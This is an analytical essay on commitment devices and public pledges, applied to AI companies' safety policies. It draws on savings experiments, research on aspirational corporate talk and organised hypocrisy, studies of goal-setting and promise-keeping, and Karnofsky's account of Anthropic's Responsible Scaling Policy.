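Economists have tested whether people will accept restrictions on themselves and whether the restrictions work. For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) designed a savings account with a rural bank in the Philippines. Customers chose a date or an amount and could not withdraw their money until they reached it. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, so the restriction was its only attraction. The researchers randomly divided 1,777 current and former customers into three groups and surveyed them. They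 offered the account to one group, encouraged another to save more in ordinary accounts, and left the third alone.

Of the 710 people offered an account, 202 (28%) opened one. Women whose survey answers suggested they were more impatient about the present than about the future were especially likely to do so. After a year, the average balance in the group assigned to the offer had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more than in the group left alone, or about 80% of the initial balance. This estimate is imprecise and was significant only at the 10% level. The difference from the group that received only encouragement was not statistically distinguishable from zero. But people assigned to the offer were 10 percentage points more likely than those left alone, and about 6 points more likely than those only encouraged, to have increased their savings at all.

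About half the accounts never held more than the opening deposit of 100 pesos, because the contract stopped people from withdrawing money but didn't require them to deposit more. An AI pledge can have the same gap if it forbids releasing a model without safeguards but doesn't require anybody to build them. Ashraf and her colleagues also noticed that a customer who had promised to save a certain amount could borrow the rest for five minutes, reach the target and withdraw everything. They found no sign that anyone had done this.

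Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested a harsher device on smokers in the Philippines. They offered smokers an account to pay money into for six months, all of which the smokers would lose if they then failed a urine test for nicotine. Few accepted, but smokers who were offered the account were somewhat more likely to pass the test than those who were not.

John (2020) found that people can choose the wrong restrictions for themselves. Customers in another Philippine trial agreed to make regular deposits and chose their own penalty for stopping. The offer raised average savings, but most who signed up defaulted and paid the penalty. John attributes this to many customers choosing penalties too small to overcome their lack of self-control.

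A company can make the same mistake. If it had given the trustee 8 instead of 15 and there was no outcry, breaking the pledge would cost it 13. Pausing would cost it 18, so it would break the pledge and lose the 13, and anyone who took the deposit as a guarantee would have been misled. These trials are only a loose guide to companies, though, because the savers wanted help against temptation, while a company may be happy to keep its options open.

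### Being bound to the wrong act

Strotz thought the real puzzle was why people don't bind themselves more often. He answered that they are unsure what they will want and what opportunities they will have, so they will also give things up to keep their options open. He doubted that anyone could say in general whether a person's earlier or later self should decide, and compared the two selves to brothers who take turns running a family estate. At an AI company, the managers who write a pledge are under less commercial pressure than those who must later carry it out, but they also know less about the technology.

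Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) studied this trade-off in a model of someone who is tempted to overspend but may also have a real need for money that nobody else can verify. A strict budget would prevent overspending but leave the person short in an emergency. They found that, under fairly general conditions, the best rule sets a minimum amount of saving and lets the person choose how much to save above it. An AI company could similarly bind itself to a few safeguards it is confident it will always want, and keep discretion over the rest.

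Suppose that when the condition in a pledge is met, the pledged act is right 70% of the time and wrong 30% of the time. Acting does 10 worth of good when it is right and 15 worth of harm when it is wrong. A company with full discretion never acts in the wrong cases, but it finds an excuse not to act in 60% of the right ones. An escape clause releases the company in two thirds of the wrong cases, but the company also abuses the clause in a tenth of the right ones.

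| Arrangement | Acts when right | Acts when wrong | Average value | Chance that it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding pledge | Always | Always | 7 − 4.5 = 2.5 | 100% |
| Full discretion | 40% | Never | 2.8 | 28% |
| Escape clause | 90% | One third | 6.3 − 1.5 = 4.8 | 73% |

The binding pledge is the most predictable arrangement but the least valuable. The escape clause is best, but a company that adopts it should not let people think it is certain to act, because the honest forecast is a 73% chance that it will. This ranking depends on how far people can trust the company. Discretion would be better than the escape clause if the company acted in more than about 69% of the right cases without being bound, or if it abused the clause in more than about 39% of them.

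### What makes an escape clause work

In a 1992 paper on central banks, Susanne Lohmann argued that using an escape clause should carry a penalty, but not too large a one. In her model, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, and it incurs a penalty if it overrules the banker. In ordinary times the penalty is enough to deter the government, so the banker can be strict. After a severe shock, the government would overrule the banker despite the penalty, so the banker relaxes policy before the government steps in.

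A company could apply this idea by agreeing to pay 25 whenever it uses its escape clause. If pausing would normally cost it 18 on balance, it would pause. If a rival's sudden progress raised that cost to 40, it would pay the 25 and carry on. But the fee makes the decision depend on what a pause would cost the company, not on whether pausing is right for everyone else. Pausing may cost the company most during a fierce race, when the public is also in most danger.

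The escape clause can instead depend on an event that outsiders can check. The Philippine bank would release customers' savings early if they brought a hospital bill, a relative's death certificate or official proof that they had moved away. Customers could not withdraw the money early just because saving no longer seemed wise to them. Nobody used the clause in the first six months.

If an escape clause is too generous, the pledge may no longer persuade the people it is meant for. In one of Gauthier's examples, a farmer wants a neighbour's help with the harvest and offers to help in return. There is a 20% chance that returning the favour will be a bad deal for the farmer. The neighbour gets 10 if the farmer returns the help, nothing if the farmer doesn't, and 9 by working alone. If the farmer promises to help only if it turns out to be worthwhile, the neighbour can expect just 8 (80% of 10)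 and will refuse, so the farmer needs to make an unconditional promise to get the help. A pledge with exceptions may likewise fail to persuade an engineer who would join an AI company only if it was sure to pause.

### Karnofsky's case against rigid commitments

Karnofsky accepts that people who distrust AI companies have a fair reason to want strict promises. But he thinks good ones are harder to write than he once believed, because AI changes so fast that a company may be stuck with measures that no longer help. He says the RSP led Anthropic to concentrate on stopping thieves from copying its models, partly by limiting how quickly data could leave its systems, and he worries that it therefore neglected many duller security improvements. He also warns that when staff think a requirement is unreasonable, they may follow its wording but ignore its purpose.

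Karnofsky applies the same reasoning to pauses. He thinks it might someday be right for one company to pause alone, but he has very little confidence that anyone can specify the circumstances in advance. A company might reach its threshold without being able to show that the risk is either low or high, as happened to Anthropic with biological weapons. He expects that pausing then would make the company look alarmist and encourage its rivals. The same uncertainty is a problem for METR's proposed escape clause, since a company using it has to call its own scaling unsafe. Karnofsky now thinks the proposal was based on too much confidence in how clearly tests would reveal the danger.

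Karnofsky thinks the pledged act would be wrong much more often than the 30% of the time assumed in the example. If it were right only half the time, a binding pledge would lose 2.5 on average, which is worse than never acting. His critics think a pause would usually be right and that a company left to itself would rarely choose one. If the act were right 70% of the time and a company with discretion took it in fewer than about 36% of the cases where it was right, even a rigid pledge would be better than discretion. Karnofsky's forecast that no leading company would pause alone supports the critics' view of how companies behave, but not their view that a pause would usually be right.

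His other objection is that when meeting a trigger would lead to large losses, the people who decide whether it has been met come under pressure, as he says happened at Anthropic. Stronger binding can increase that pressure. Before the company in the first example made its deposit, it expected to lose about 9 on average if it found that its safeguards were late. It would pause and lose 18 if it faced an outcry, and otherwise break the pledge and lose 5. With the deposit, it always pauses and loses 18. The deposit makes the pledge credible, but it also doubles what the company can save by deciding that its safeguards are good enough. To remove that temptation, the company would have to let someone else decide.

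## The view that ambitious pledges are worth making even if they may be missed

Most corporate pledges put no money at risk and leave the company to judge its own performance. Some researchers who study organisations think ambitious pledges are still worth making, because they can lead to improvements the company would not otherwise have made. They also think outsiders are too quick to call a company a hypocrite when its conduct falls short of its words, since large changes take years.

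Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013), in *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, made this case about corporate social responsibility (CSR), which covers companies' efforts on matters such as pollution and human rights. They used "aspirational talk" to mean a company's descriptions of itself that its practices don't yet match. They argued that this gap can lead the company to improve, even if it never fully lives up to its words.

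Aspirational talk includes stated aims, such as "We aim to halve our emissions", but also claims like "sustainability guides everything we do" from a company where it plainly doesn't. In *Timely Hypocrisy?*, Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2020) acknowledge that companies tend to describe their ideals as if they had already reached them, partly to motivate staff and partly to improve their reputations. Some aspirational talk is therefore false, so it can't all be defended as honest.

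### From a public statement to a budget

Suppose an AI company announces that it will have safeguard X before it trains model Y. An engineer who needs ten more people for X can now quote the announcement at a budget meeting, and a manager who refuses has to explain why the company should risk missing a public target. Journalists and campaigners ask about progress, and they will suspect that the company has done nothing if it stays silent. To have something to report, the company puts someone in charge of the work, and that person asks for money and staff. Each report prompts more detailed questions.

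Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2021), in *Talk-action Dynamics*, stress that the company doesn't control this process, because much depends on how other people respond. They describe four forms of aspirational talk, which can overlap or recur in any order. When people are exploring ideas, as in a brainstorm, nobody expects them to act on what they say. When managers formulate a goal, they often keep it vague so that different groups can all support it. Once people start asking for results, the vagueness becomes a problem, because staff need to know what to do. When people evaluate the company's record, a vague goal becomes useful again, because the company can deny that it meant anything more definite.

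In this account, ambitious talk leads to action in large part because critics keep pressing companies to follow through. These critics believe that companies should live up to their words and suspect that a particular company won't. Christensen and colleagues expect the talk to change little if nobody is watching.

In *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?*, Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert (2012) studied the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard for banks that finance large projects such as dams, mines and power plants. Ten banks launched it in June 2003, after campaigners attacked four of them over their lending, and 70 institutions had adopted it by September 2011. One campaigner complained that a bank could join just by issuing a press release. The researchers interviewed 34 people, including bankers, campaigners and consultants, and analysed more than 750 documents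 from 2003 to 2010.

At first the banks talked mainly about how many of them had joined and why joining was good business. Campaigners replied that little had changed. Some interviewees described ways to get around the rules, such as inventing a milder risk category for a dangerous project or relabelling a loan as ordinary corporate finance. From about 2007 the banks talked more about putting the principles into practice and began to repeat the campaigners' demands for public reporting and enforcement. Haack and colleagues call this moral entrapment and argue that it produces a "creeping commitment," in which a bank that keeps promising to do better is eventually forced to do so.

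Some of the pressure came from inside the banks, where staff who applied the principles often wanted their employers to go further. One campaigner said these employees needed outside groups to help them overcome their colleagues' resistance. Anthropic staff who told Habryka to hold the company to its RSP may have wanted similar help. Bankers whose employers hadn't joined the scheme worried that the principles "may get out of control," so they evidently didn't think joining was an empty gesture.

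However, Haack and colleagues documented a change in how banks talked, and had no direct evidence that any bank had changed its lending. They also couldn't show that the campaigners had caused the change in talk. One campaigner told them that banks usually resisted a demand and then, some years later, offered a "very much watered down" version of it, such as a working group. When the banks produced a draft of the third version of the principles, seven years after the second, BankTrack, a network of campaign groups, complained that the banks were still financing tar sands, coal-fired power plants and Arctic drilling.

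Haack and colleagues conclude that letting companies join such schemes easily and tolerating slow progress may be better than punishing every shortfall. This advice fits poorly with their own account, in which the banks seem to have acted because campaigners would not tolerate slow progress.

Other studies also provide better evidence of how aspirational talk spreads than of what it achieves. In *Aspirational Talk in Strategy Texts*, Penttilä (2020) followed one organisation's strategy reviews over 20 years. Aspirations entered the official documents during meetings with outsiders, and managers later elaborated on them and extended them to new parts of the business. Lisa Koep interviewed CSR professionals in Britain, Ireland and the United States, and Emerald Publishing's *Tweet this* reports that one executive called public statements a "commitment device." However, people who write such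 statements for a living have some incentive to believe they matter.

### Talk that replaces action

Brunsson's *Organizing for Inconsistencies* (1986) gave a less hopeful account, which he later developed under the name organised hypocrisy. He had studied Swedish local governments, whose voters want incompatible things. An organisation facing such demands can please one group with what it says, another with what it formally decides and a third with what it does.

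In one Swedish city, voters wanted many large building projects, but there was money for only one. Before an election, the leading politicians put a new school at the top of a list of 44 projects and campaigned on building it as soon as possible. A few weeks after the election, they ranked it second to last. The next budget left out the school and included four other projects. The city built one of those, a town hall.

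Brunsson points out that an organization can contradict itself even if nobody in it does, because different departments may each mean what they say. At an AI company, a safety team might sincerely write that a safeguard will be in place before release, while another team sets a release date that leaves no time for it. Each team could honestly defend its own document, but anyone who relied on the safety policy would be misled.

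Brunsson also thought that talk in one direction makes it easier to act in the other. A company that sets up a council on equality, for instance, reassures people that it is dealing with the problem, so it can put off acting. Christensen and colleagues object that he treats this as the general rule and neglects how talk can change conduct over time. But they accept that talk sometimes has the effect he describes. Several large chocolate makers have declared their support for ending child slavery, while cheap cocoa from West Africa still depends on child labour.

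Both sides could be right about the same pledge. Suppose that without a pledge there is a 20% chance that a company builds a safeguard voluntarily and, independently, a 40% chance that regulators force it to. The overall chance that it builds the safeguard is then 52% (1 − 0.8 × 0.6). If a pledge raises the chance of voluntary action to 35%, because staff can cite it, but cuts the chance of regulation to 10%, because officials think the company is already handling the problem, the overall chance falls to about 42% (1 − 0.65 × 0.9). Someone who studied only the company would conclude that the pledge had worked. The pledge would have to raise the chance of voluntary action to about 47% to bring the overall chance back to 52%.

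These accounts are hard to test against each other before a target's deadline has passed. A company that has done nothing after five years may be stalling, or it may be in the early stages of a slow change. Christensen and colleagues want companies and their critics to negotiate reasonable timescales in public, which would at least settle when a delay counts as a failure.

Employees may lose patience before outsiders do. Winkler, Etter and Castelló (2020) argue in *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* that when managers persuade themselves with their own rhetoric, staff start checking it against what they see at work, and disengage if the managers carry on regardless. To avoid this, they say, managers have to let employees contest the aspiration and restate it in terms of what responsible practice means in their own jobs. This argument is theoretical. *Inspire Responsibly* (2024),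 a book, warns that staff who notice the gap between talk and practice may become demotivated or exhausted, and that the gap may even encourage misconduct.

### What the RSP changed inside Anthropic

Karnofsky has described in detail how the RSP affected Anthropic's staff. He judges it largely as a forcing function, a public goal or deadline that makes an organisation do work it would otherwise put off.

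Karnofsky is most positive about the RSP's effect on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it is supposed to refuse. He believes that Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks about chemical and biological weapons better than they would have without something very like the RSP. Researchers prioritized filters for such requests largely because of the policy. Engineers then had to build the filters into the live service and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to answer customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and get partner companies that offered the models to use the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities and their own views of the danger. Karnofsky thinks they cooperated because everyone knew that the company had publicly declared the goal and its leaders supported it.

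Anthropic also published a report on these safeguards in May 2025. Karnofsky says that when colleagues later suggested changing a filter or granting an exemption, someone would often point out that they would have to explain it in the next update. Staff were using the public report to restrain one another before any critic had complained. He is unsure, though, whether the extra resistance to jailbreaks was worth the effort.

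Karnofsky thinks the results for security were mixed. The policy led Anthropic to expand its security work, but staff disagreed about what the ASL-3 standard required. Some believed they had to stop even technically skilled employees with authorised access from stealing a model, which he considers unrealistic in the time they had. Others thought the standard did not cover such insiders. He suspects Anthropic would have met this easier version of the standard without the limits on outgoing data that took up much of its effort.

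Karnofsky says the urgency that had driven staff's work on ASL-3 disappeared for the next level, ASL-4. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant capabilities within two years, which he thought was too soon to have the protections ready.

He concludes that public goals work best when they are ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial. A goal is robustly beneficial if the work towards it should still look like a good use of people's time when circumstances change. He compares the company to a five-kilometre runner, who will run faster trying to beat a personal record than trying to beat the world record.

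This is one insider's account, with no comparison group. Anthropic reports that some other companies have also built filters against requests about biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the RSP. If the RSP's example prompted them, it achieved more than Karnofsky credits it with. If they would have built the filters anyway, Anthropic might have built its own without the RSP. Karnofsky also led the rewrite, so he has reason to credit the public goals he kept and blame the requirements he removed.

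His conclusion about achievable goals is plausible but hard to apply in advance. He says the jailbreak goal *turned out* to be achievable, and he had once hoped that some seemingly impossible goals would too. The ASL-4 requirements were also largely undefined, so staff may have lacked drive because they didn't know what to build. Experiments on stretch goals can separate these explanations better than one company's history can.

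Anthropic has tried to follow his advice in its Frontier Safety Roadmap and says it will openly grade its own progress. One goal is to launch "moonshot R&D" projects on information security. The company can meet that goal by starting the projects, even if none of them makes its models harder to steal.

Falling short may also do more harm in AI than in the fields where researchers have studied aspirational talk. A company that pledges to halve its emissions and cuts them by a third has still done some good, but an AI company that builds most of the defences it needs against a well-funded thief may still lose its model. The Equator banks took about four years just to start talking more about implementation, which is twice the time Anthropic's leaders thought they might have.

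### Who gains when listeners don't know

Christensen and colleagues deliberately leave out whether the speaker is sincere, arguing that a spokesperson's state of mind is hard to establish and doesn't determine whether the statement succeeds. That is fair when judging a pledge's effects, since an engineer can quote a target at a budget meeting whether or not the chief executive meant it. But it limits their argument to showing that overstated pledges are useful.

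A company doesn't mislead people who know that its pledge is an aspiration. An official who reads "we are aiming for June and think we have a 40% chance" can plan for a miss. Karnofsky's account suggests that such a target could still motivate staff, because he credits their effort to a declared goal with leadership's backing, which didn't require anyone to overestimate the chance of success. But outside critics might lose some leverage. Campaigners could accuse the Equator banks of breaking their word because the banks had signed up to a standard. Their case would have been weaker if the banks had only said they hoped to follow it.

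A company has a reason to leave the meaning of an ambitious pledge unclear. Christensen and colleagues cite the philosopher J. L. Austin's point that it is often hard to tell whether a statement is a report, a promise, an intention or a forecast. Their example is "We shall be sustainable," and they add that organisations may want to keep such statements ambiguous. The company gets credit from people who hear a promise, and its safety staff may also benefit, since they can treat the pledge as a promise when they ask for money.

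The misunderstanding harms the engineer who took a job because of the pledge and the people whom a postponed rule would have protected. It also harms competitors that honestly announce modest targets, because they look less ambitious. As exaggerated claims multiply, listeners may stop believing any of them, which Christensen and colleagues call "aspirational inflation."

A defender could reply that the public also benefits if critics mistake an aspiration for a promise and push the company to build real safeguards. That may sometimes happen, but the company would be deciding for other people that they are better off misinformed, and it would be the first to benefit from their mistake.

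## Does announcing a goal change what people do? The experiments

Anyone who defends an overstated pledge assumes that a more modest one would achieve less. How much less depends on how strongly people respond to an announcement, which is the slope of f(p) in the examples of self-fulfilling forecasts. Experiments by psychologists and economists on predictions, goals and promises give a rough idea of this response, though mostly for individuals.

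### Predicting one's own conduct

In 1980 the psychologist Steven Sherman asked some people to predict whether they would agree to a request. Later, someone made the request both to them and to people who had made no prediction. Spangenberg and Greenwald (1999), in *Social Influence by Requesting Self-Prophecy*, give the results of his three experiments:

| Request | People | Agreed without predicting | Predicted they would agree | Agreed after predicting |
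|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write an essay against one's own opinion | 36 | 67% | 29% | 33% |
| Sing the US national anthem over the phone | 52 | 68% | 44% | 42% |
| Collect money for a cancer charity for three hours | 91 | 4% | 48% | 31% |

Sherman called these errors of prediction "self-erasing." In the charity experiment, the share of people who predicted they would help was 44 percentage points higher than the share who agreed to help without first being asked for a prediction. Asking for a prediction raised agreement by 27 points, about 60% of that gap, so the predictions were still 17 points too high. However, Sherman measured whether people *agreed* to collect money, so they could live up to their prediction by saying yes a second time, before doing any of the work.

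For *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote* (1987), Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues telephoned Ohio State University students who had registered to vote on campus, the evening before the 1984 US presidential election. Callers asked 32 of them, chosen at random, whether they expected to vote, and all 32 said yes. They did not ask the other 28. Official records showed that 26 of the 32 voted (81%), compared with 16 of the 28 (57%).

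This was a striking result from a tiny sample. It passed the usual test of statistical significance but failed a stricter version. The callers also asked students who said yes for their most important reason for voting, so the prediction wasn't the only difference between the groups. In a companion experiment on registering to vote, with 62 students, the difference was about 10 points and could easily have been due to chance.

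Gerber, Orlich and Smith (2003), in *Self-prophecy effects and voter turnout*, repeated the voting study with a larger and more typical group of voters and found no effect. According to *Self-Prophecy Effects and Voter Turnout in the United States*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, the researchers telephoned 1,160 registered voters in a New England town just before the March 2000 presidential primary. They randomly assigned people to be asked for a prediction, a reason for voting, both or neither. Turnout was much the same in all four groups. Earlier work had suggested that occasional voters would be the easiest to influence, but they did not respond either.

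Nickerson and Rogers (2010), in *Do You Have a Voting Plan?*, ran a far larger test before Pennsylvania's 2008 Democratic primary. From a sample of 287,228 registered Democrats, they assigned about 19,400 to each of three kinds of phone call and did not call the rest. In the first kind, callers only reminded people to vote. In the second, they also asked whether people intended to vote. In the third and longest, they also asked for the details of a plan, including when people would vote, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing just before.

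The reminder had no effect. Asking people whether they intended to vote raised turnout by an estimated 2 percentage points among those the callers reached, but this estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. The call that included the planning questions raised turnout by 4.1 points. All of that gain came from people who were the only eligible voter in their household, whose turnout rose by 9.1 points. They were more likely than others to answer "don't know" to the planning questions, so the call may have prompted them to make a plan they lacked. A pledge might similarly help a company most if it hasn't yet decided who will build a safeguard or when.

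Listeners should be wary of such predictions even when making them does some good. Rogers, ten Brinke and Carney (2016), in *Unacquainted callers can predict which citizens will vote*, found in two studies that most people who said they would vote did not. The campaign callers who spoke to them could partly tell who would.

*The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 published tests covering about 55,000 people. The average effect was 0.24 standard deviations, or 0.15 after correcting for unpublished studies that found little effect. If half of a group would have acted anyway, an effect of 0.15 means about six or seven more people in every hundred do so.

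Asking people to predict their behaviour had an average effect of 0.29. Asking what they intended to do had an effect of 0.12, which was not reliably different from zero, though the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. This is mildly encouraging for people who want companies to publish forecasts, because a prediction seems to change behaviour at least as much as a declared intention. But the effect was smaller for difficult actions, and it was 0.17 in field settings against 0.38 in laboratories. Pausing the training of an AI model would be a difficult action in a field setting, so the effect on it may be small.

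*Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) covers trials in which researchers asked people any kind of question about their health behaviour or their attitudes to it, so only some involved predictions. The average effect across 43 trials was 0.06. In six of them, with about 59,000 people, the researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only favourable results. Their average effect was −0.02, compared with 0.09 in the other 37. The 22 trials with the lowest risk of bias still showed a small effect of 0.07, so questions may sometimes change behaviour a little. None of this later work supports a jump as large as the one among the Ohio students.

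### Predicting when a job will be finished

Many corporate pledges name a date, and people usually expect to finish projects sooner than they do. In *Finishing on time*, Buehler, Peetz and Griffin (2010) tested whether predicting an early finish makes people finish sooner. They led some participants to predict an early finish and others a late one by using anchoring, in which a suggested starting figure pulls people's estimates towards it. The optimists therefore weren't simply the people keenest to get the job done.

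In four experiments, the predicted date affected when people finished tasks done in a single session, but not tasks that took several sessions. Buehler and colleagues conclude that a prediction helps people get started but that its influence fades over a long project.

AI companies would most like an optimistic date to speed up work on new safeguards, but it is likely to help least there, because that work takes many people many months. Suppose a company honestly expects a safeguard to take twelve months but announces nine. If each month cut from the announced time shortens the work by a fifth of a month, the work takes 11.4 months, and anyone who planned around the announcement is wrong by 2.4 months. If the announcement has no effect, they are wrong by three. The company might do better to divide the work into short tasks with a date for each, since the predictions did speed up tasks that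 people could finish in one go, but the experiments did not test that approach.

### Setting goals

A manager can give staff a target without anyone predicting that they will reach it. In 2002 the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham reviewed several decades of research on such goals. Their main finding was that people with specific, difficult goals do better than people told to do their best. In the meta-analyses they cite, the difference was roughly 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations, several times the corrected effect of asking for a prediction.

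Latham had helped run one of the best-known studies, published in 1975, with logging-truck drivers. When their employer told them to do their best, they loaded their trucks to about 60% of the legal weight limit. After they received a goal of 94%, their loads rose to around 90% within months. The study had no comparison group, so something else may have contributed to the increase. The drivers could also control their loads and see how close they were to the limit.

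Locke and Latham say that goals improve performance when people are committed to them, have the necessary ability and get feedback on their progress. The effect is weaker for complex tasks. When people don't yet know how to do a task, a difficult performance target can make them perform worse than if they were told to do their best. These conditions are poorly met when the goal is to build a safeguard that nobody has worked out how to build.

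Goals can also lead people to misreport their results. In 2004 Maurice Schweitzer, Lisa Ordóñez and Bambi Douma reported an experiment in which people solved word puzzles and recorded their own scores. Those who missed a specific goal were more likely to overstate their scores than those told to do their best, especially if they fell just short. Karnofsky described a related pressure on Anthropic's assessments of its own models.

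In *Stretch goals and the distribution of organizational performance*, Gary, Yang and colleagues (2017) studied stretch goals, which are far above what an organisation would normally achieve. They ran two experiments in which people managed a simulated company with either a moderate goal or a stretch goal. An earlier version of the paper, *Stretch Goals, Managerial Responses, and the Distribution of Performance*, describes one set-up, in which participants had profit goals in a simulation called People Express.

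Stretch goals did not raise average performance. A few participants did better with them, but many abandoned them for lower goals or just tried to avoid bankruptcy. Results therefore varied more between companies, with a few very good results far above the rest. Participants who saw that they were far from a stretch goal also became more willing to take risks and less committed to the goal.

Such results can mislead. Suppose ten companies with moderate goals each earn a profit of 10. With stretch goals, eight of them earn 7, one earns 14 and one earns 30. The average is still 10, but most companies are worse off. If business magazines write about the one that earned 30, its rivals may conclude that they should set stretch goals too.

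The wider spread could be worse for AI safety than for profits. An investor who owned shares in all ten companies would do equally well with a wide spread or a narrow one. But if the danger to the public comes mostly from the AI companies with the weakest safeguards, one company's outstanding safeguards can't make up for poor ones at the other nine. A manager who is far behind on a safety goal and starts taking bigger risks may also endanger people outside the company.

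The experiments also bear on whether Anthropic's staff lost their urgency about the ASL-4 safeguards because the requirements were too hard or because they were largely undefined. The participants in the simulation had clear profit goals, and many still gave up. So a goal that is too hard can reduce people's effort even when it is clear. Vagueness may have made matters worse at Anthropic, since goals seem to help partly because they are specific.

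Most of this research concerns having a goal, and the evidence on *announcing* one is mixed. In a 1989 study of 190 college students, John Hollenbeck and colleagues found that students were more committed to difficult grade goals when the goals were public. In 2009, Peter Gollwitzer and colleagues reported the opposite tendency for intentions tied to a person's identity, such as a law student's intention to study hard to become a good lawyer. People did less to carry out these intentions when someone else had taken notice of them, apparently because the recognition already made them feel closer to being that sort of person. An AI company that describes itself as careful may likewise do less to carry out its safety policy if it receives praise for the policy first.

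### Keeping promises

Economists have studied promises mainly in games between strangers who have no legal or reputational reason to keep their word. In 2006 Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg let players send each other messages before a game of trust, and asked them what they expected. They argued that a promise raises other people's expectations, and that people keep their promises because they would feel guilty about disappointing them. But the players chose whether to promise, so those who did may have been more generous to begin with.

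Christoph Vanberg (2008) separated promises from the expectations they create by giving some players a new partner after they had exchanged messages. The new partner might have received the same promise from someone else, and so might expect just as much. People were more likely to keep their own promise than to honour another person's, which suggests that they care about keeping their word for its own sake. Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer (2017) used an unreliable random device to change how much the other player expected, and found that this also affected whether people kept their promises.

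In *Promises, Expectations & Causation* (2018), Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues combined the two approaches in an experiment with 192 students in Rome, who made 768 decisions over eight rounds. In each round, pairs of students exchanged short messages, and about three-quarters of them promised to be generous. A computer then chose one student in each pair to decide between taking 14 tokens, which left the partner with nothing, and taking 10, which gave the partner a five-in-six chance of receiving 12.

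Before the decision, the computer gave some students a new partner. The chance of this was either 25% or 75%, and everyone knew which it was, but only the student making the decision found out whether it had happened. Students who had received a promise expected more when a switch was unlikely, because they thought people would be more inclined to keep their own promises. The table shows how often the deciding student made the generous choice when the partner had received a promise:

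| Student making the decision | Partner expects more (25% chance of a switch) | Partner expects less (75% chance of a switch) |
|---|---|---|
| Had made the promise to this partner | 51% | 58% |
| Had made a promise to a different partner | 47% | 28% |
| Had made no promise | 29% | 27% |

Students who still had their original partner were no more likely to keep their promise when the partner expected more, which counts against the guilt explanation. When switches were common, 58% kept their own promise, but only 28% of those who had promised someone else honoured the promise their new partner had received, which supports Vanberg. When switches were rare, the figures were 51% and 47%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

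These results are less conclusive than you might expect from the number of decisions, because Di Bartolomeo and colleagues compared averages across only six sessions and could easily have missed a real effect. The clearest sign that people valued keeping their own word also appeared only in the second half of the experiment.

A chief executive who inherits a predecessor's pledge is in a similar position to a student with a new partner. If people keep promises mainly because they gave their word, a pledge may lose much of its force when the leadership changes. Expectations may still help, since among students who had promised someone else, 47% were generous to a new partner who expected more, compared with 28% to one who expected less. A chief executive also speaks for the same company as her predecessor, so she may feel more bound than a stranger would.

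The students who received promises were too trusting. On a scale from 0 (certain the other person would be selfish) to 1 (certain they would be generous), their guesses averaged 0.74 when switches were rare and 0.55 when they were common. The students deciding for them were generous only about 49% and 35% of the time, respectively. Promisers had a fairly good idea of how much people trusted them, guessing averages of 0.80 and 0.66. Even so, nearly half of those who still faced the person they had promised took the 14 tokens.

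### Pledging in a group

Many pledges are part of a joint effort in which each party would prefer the others to contribute most of what is needed. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2016) studied such pledges in a laboratory game based on the "pledge and review" approach to climate negotiations. Members of a group chose a collective target, pledged individual contributions and then decided how much to contribute. In some groups, members also reviewed one another's efforts.

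The reviews were more likely to raise the targets and pledges than the contributions. When contributions did rise, they rose only slightly. Such reviews could therefore make pledges less accurate. For example, if a review raises the average pledge from 10 to 13 and the average contribution from 8 to 8.5, the shortfall grows from 2 to 4.5. AI companies that review one another's safety policies may likewise find it easier to ask for stronger wording than for more spending.

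### From laboratories to companies

A corporate pledge could have a larger effect than these experiments suggest. The students predicted only whether they themselves would vote, whereas a company makes its pledge publicly and its employees have to carry it out. Staff and campaigners can cite the pledge, and it can reassure teams that are each waiting for the others to act. None of the experiments on predictions or deadlines tested effects like these.

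There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect. Most of the participants had to do something simple and undemanding themselves, often within a few days. A company might have to keep a pledge to pause years later, under different managers, and give up large sums to do so. Researchers can't measure the effect of such pledges just by comparing companies that make them with companies that don't, since a company may make a pledge because it already plans to do the work.

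A better test would randomize which goals a company announces. Suppose an AI company has several dozen internal deadlines for safety work. The teams responsible first write down, in private, how likely they are to meet each one. The company randomly assigns each deadline to one of three groups. It keeps one group private, publishes another with the teams' odds, and publishes the third without odds, as statements that "we will" finish by the date. Later, people who don't know which group a deadline is in judge whether the team met it.

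The researchers would also need to track where money and staff went. A project with a published deadline might finish on time because managers moved engineers to it from a project with an unpublished one. Simply comparing the two projects would then exaggerate the benefit of publishing, because it would count both one project's gain and the other's loss. Researchers should report the spread of results, since stretch goals can help a few projects while leaving most no better off.

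Researchers running such an experiment would need about 390 deadlines in each group to detect a rise from 50% to 60% in the share met, by the usual statistical standards. With 20 in each group, they could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 30% to 70%, so several companies would probably have to pool their results. Even then, the findings would apply to deadlines and not to promises to pause, which come due too rarely to test this way.

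The most useful comparison would be between the two published groups. If teams met as many deadlines when the company published the odds as when it said "we will," the company could not claim that it had to hide the odds to motivate its staff. If they met 60% of deadlines with the odds published and 70% with "we will," defenders of overstated pledges would have evidence that exaggeration helps teams meet deadlines. But the company would still have misled people who took "we will" as a guarantee, and the work they were counting on would be late three times in ten.

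## Are public pledges kept, and does anyone notice when they are not?

People who think a pledge needs something to bind it expect companies to drop pledges they can break without penalty. Defenders of ambitious pledges reply that critics penalize companies by noticing when they fall short and saying so. Both claims depend on how often companies keep their pledges and on who checks. Climate targets have the best records, because thousands of companies have set them and some of the deadlines have passed.

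### Climate targets that ended in 2020

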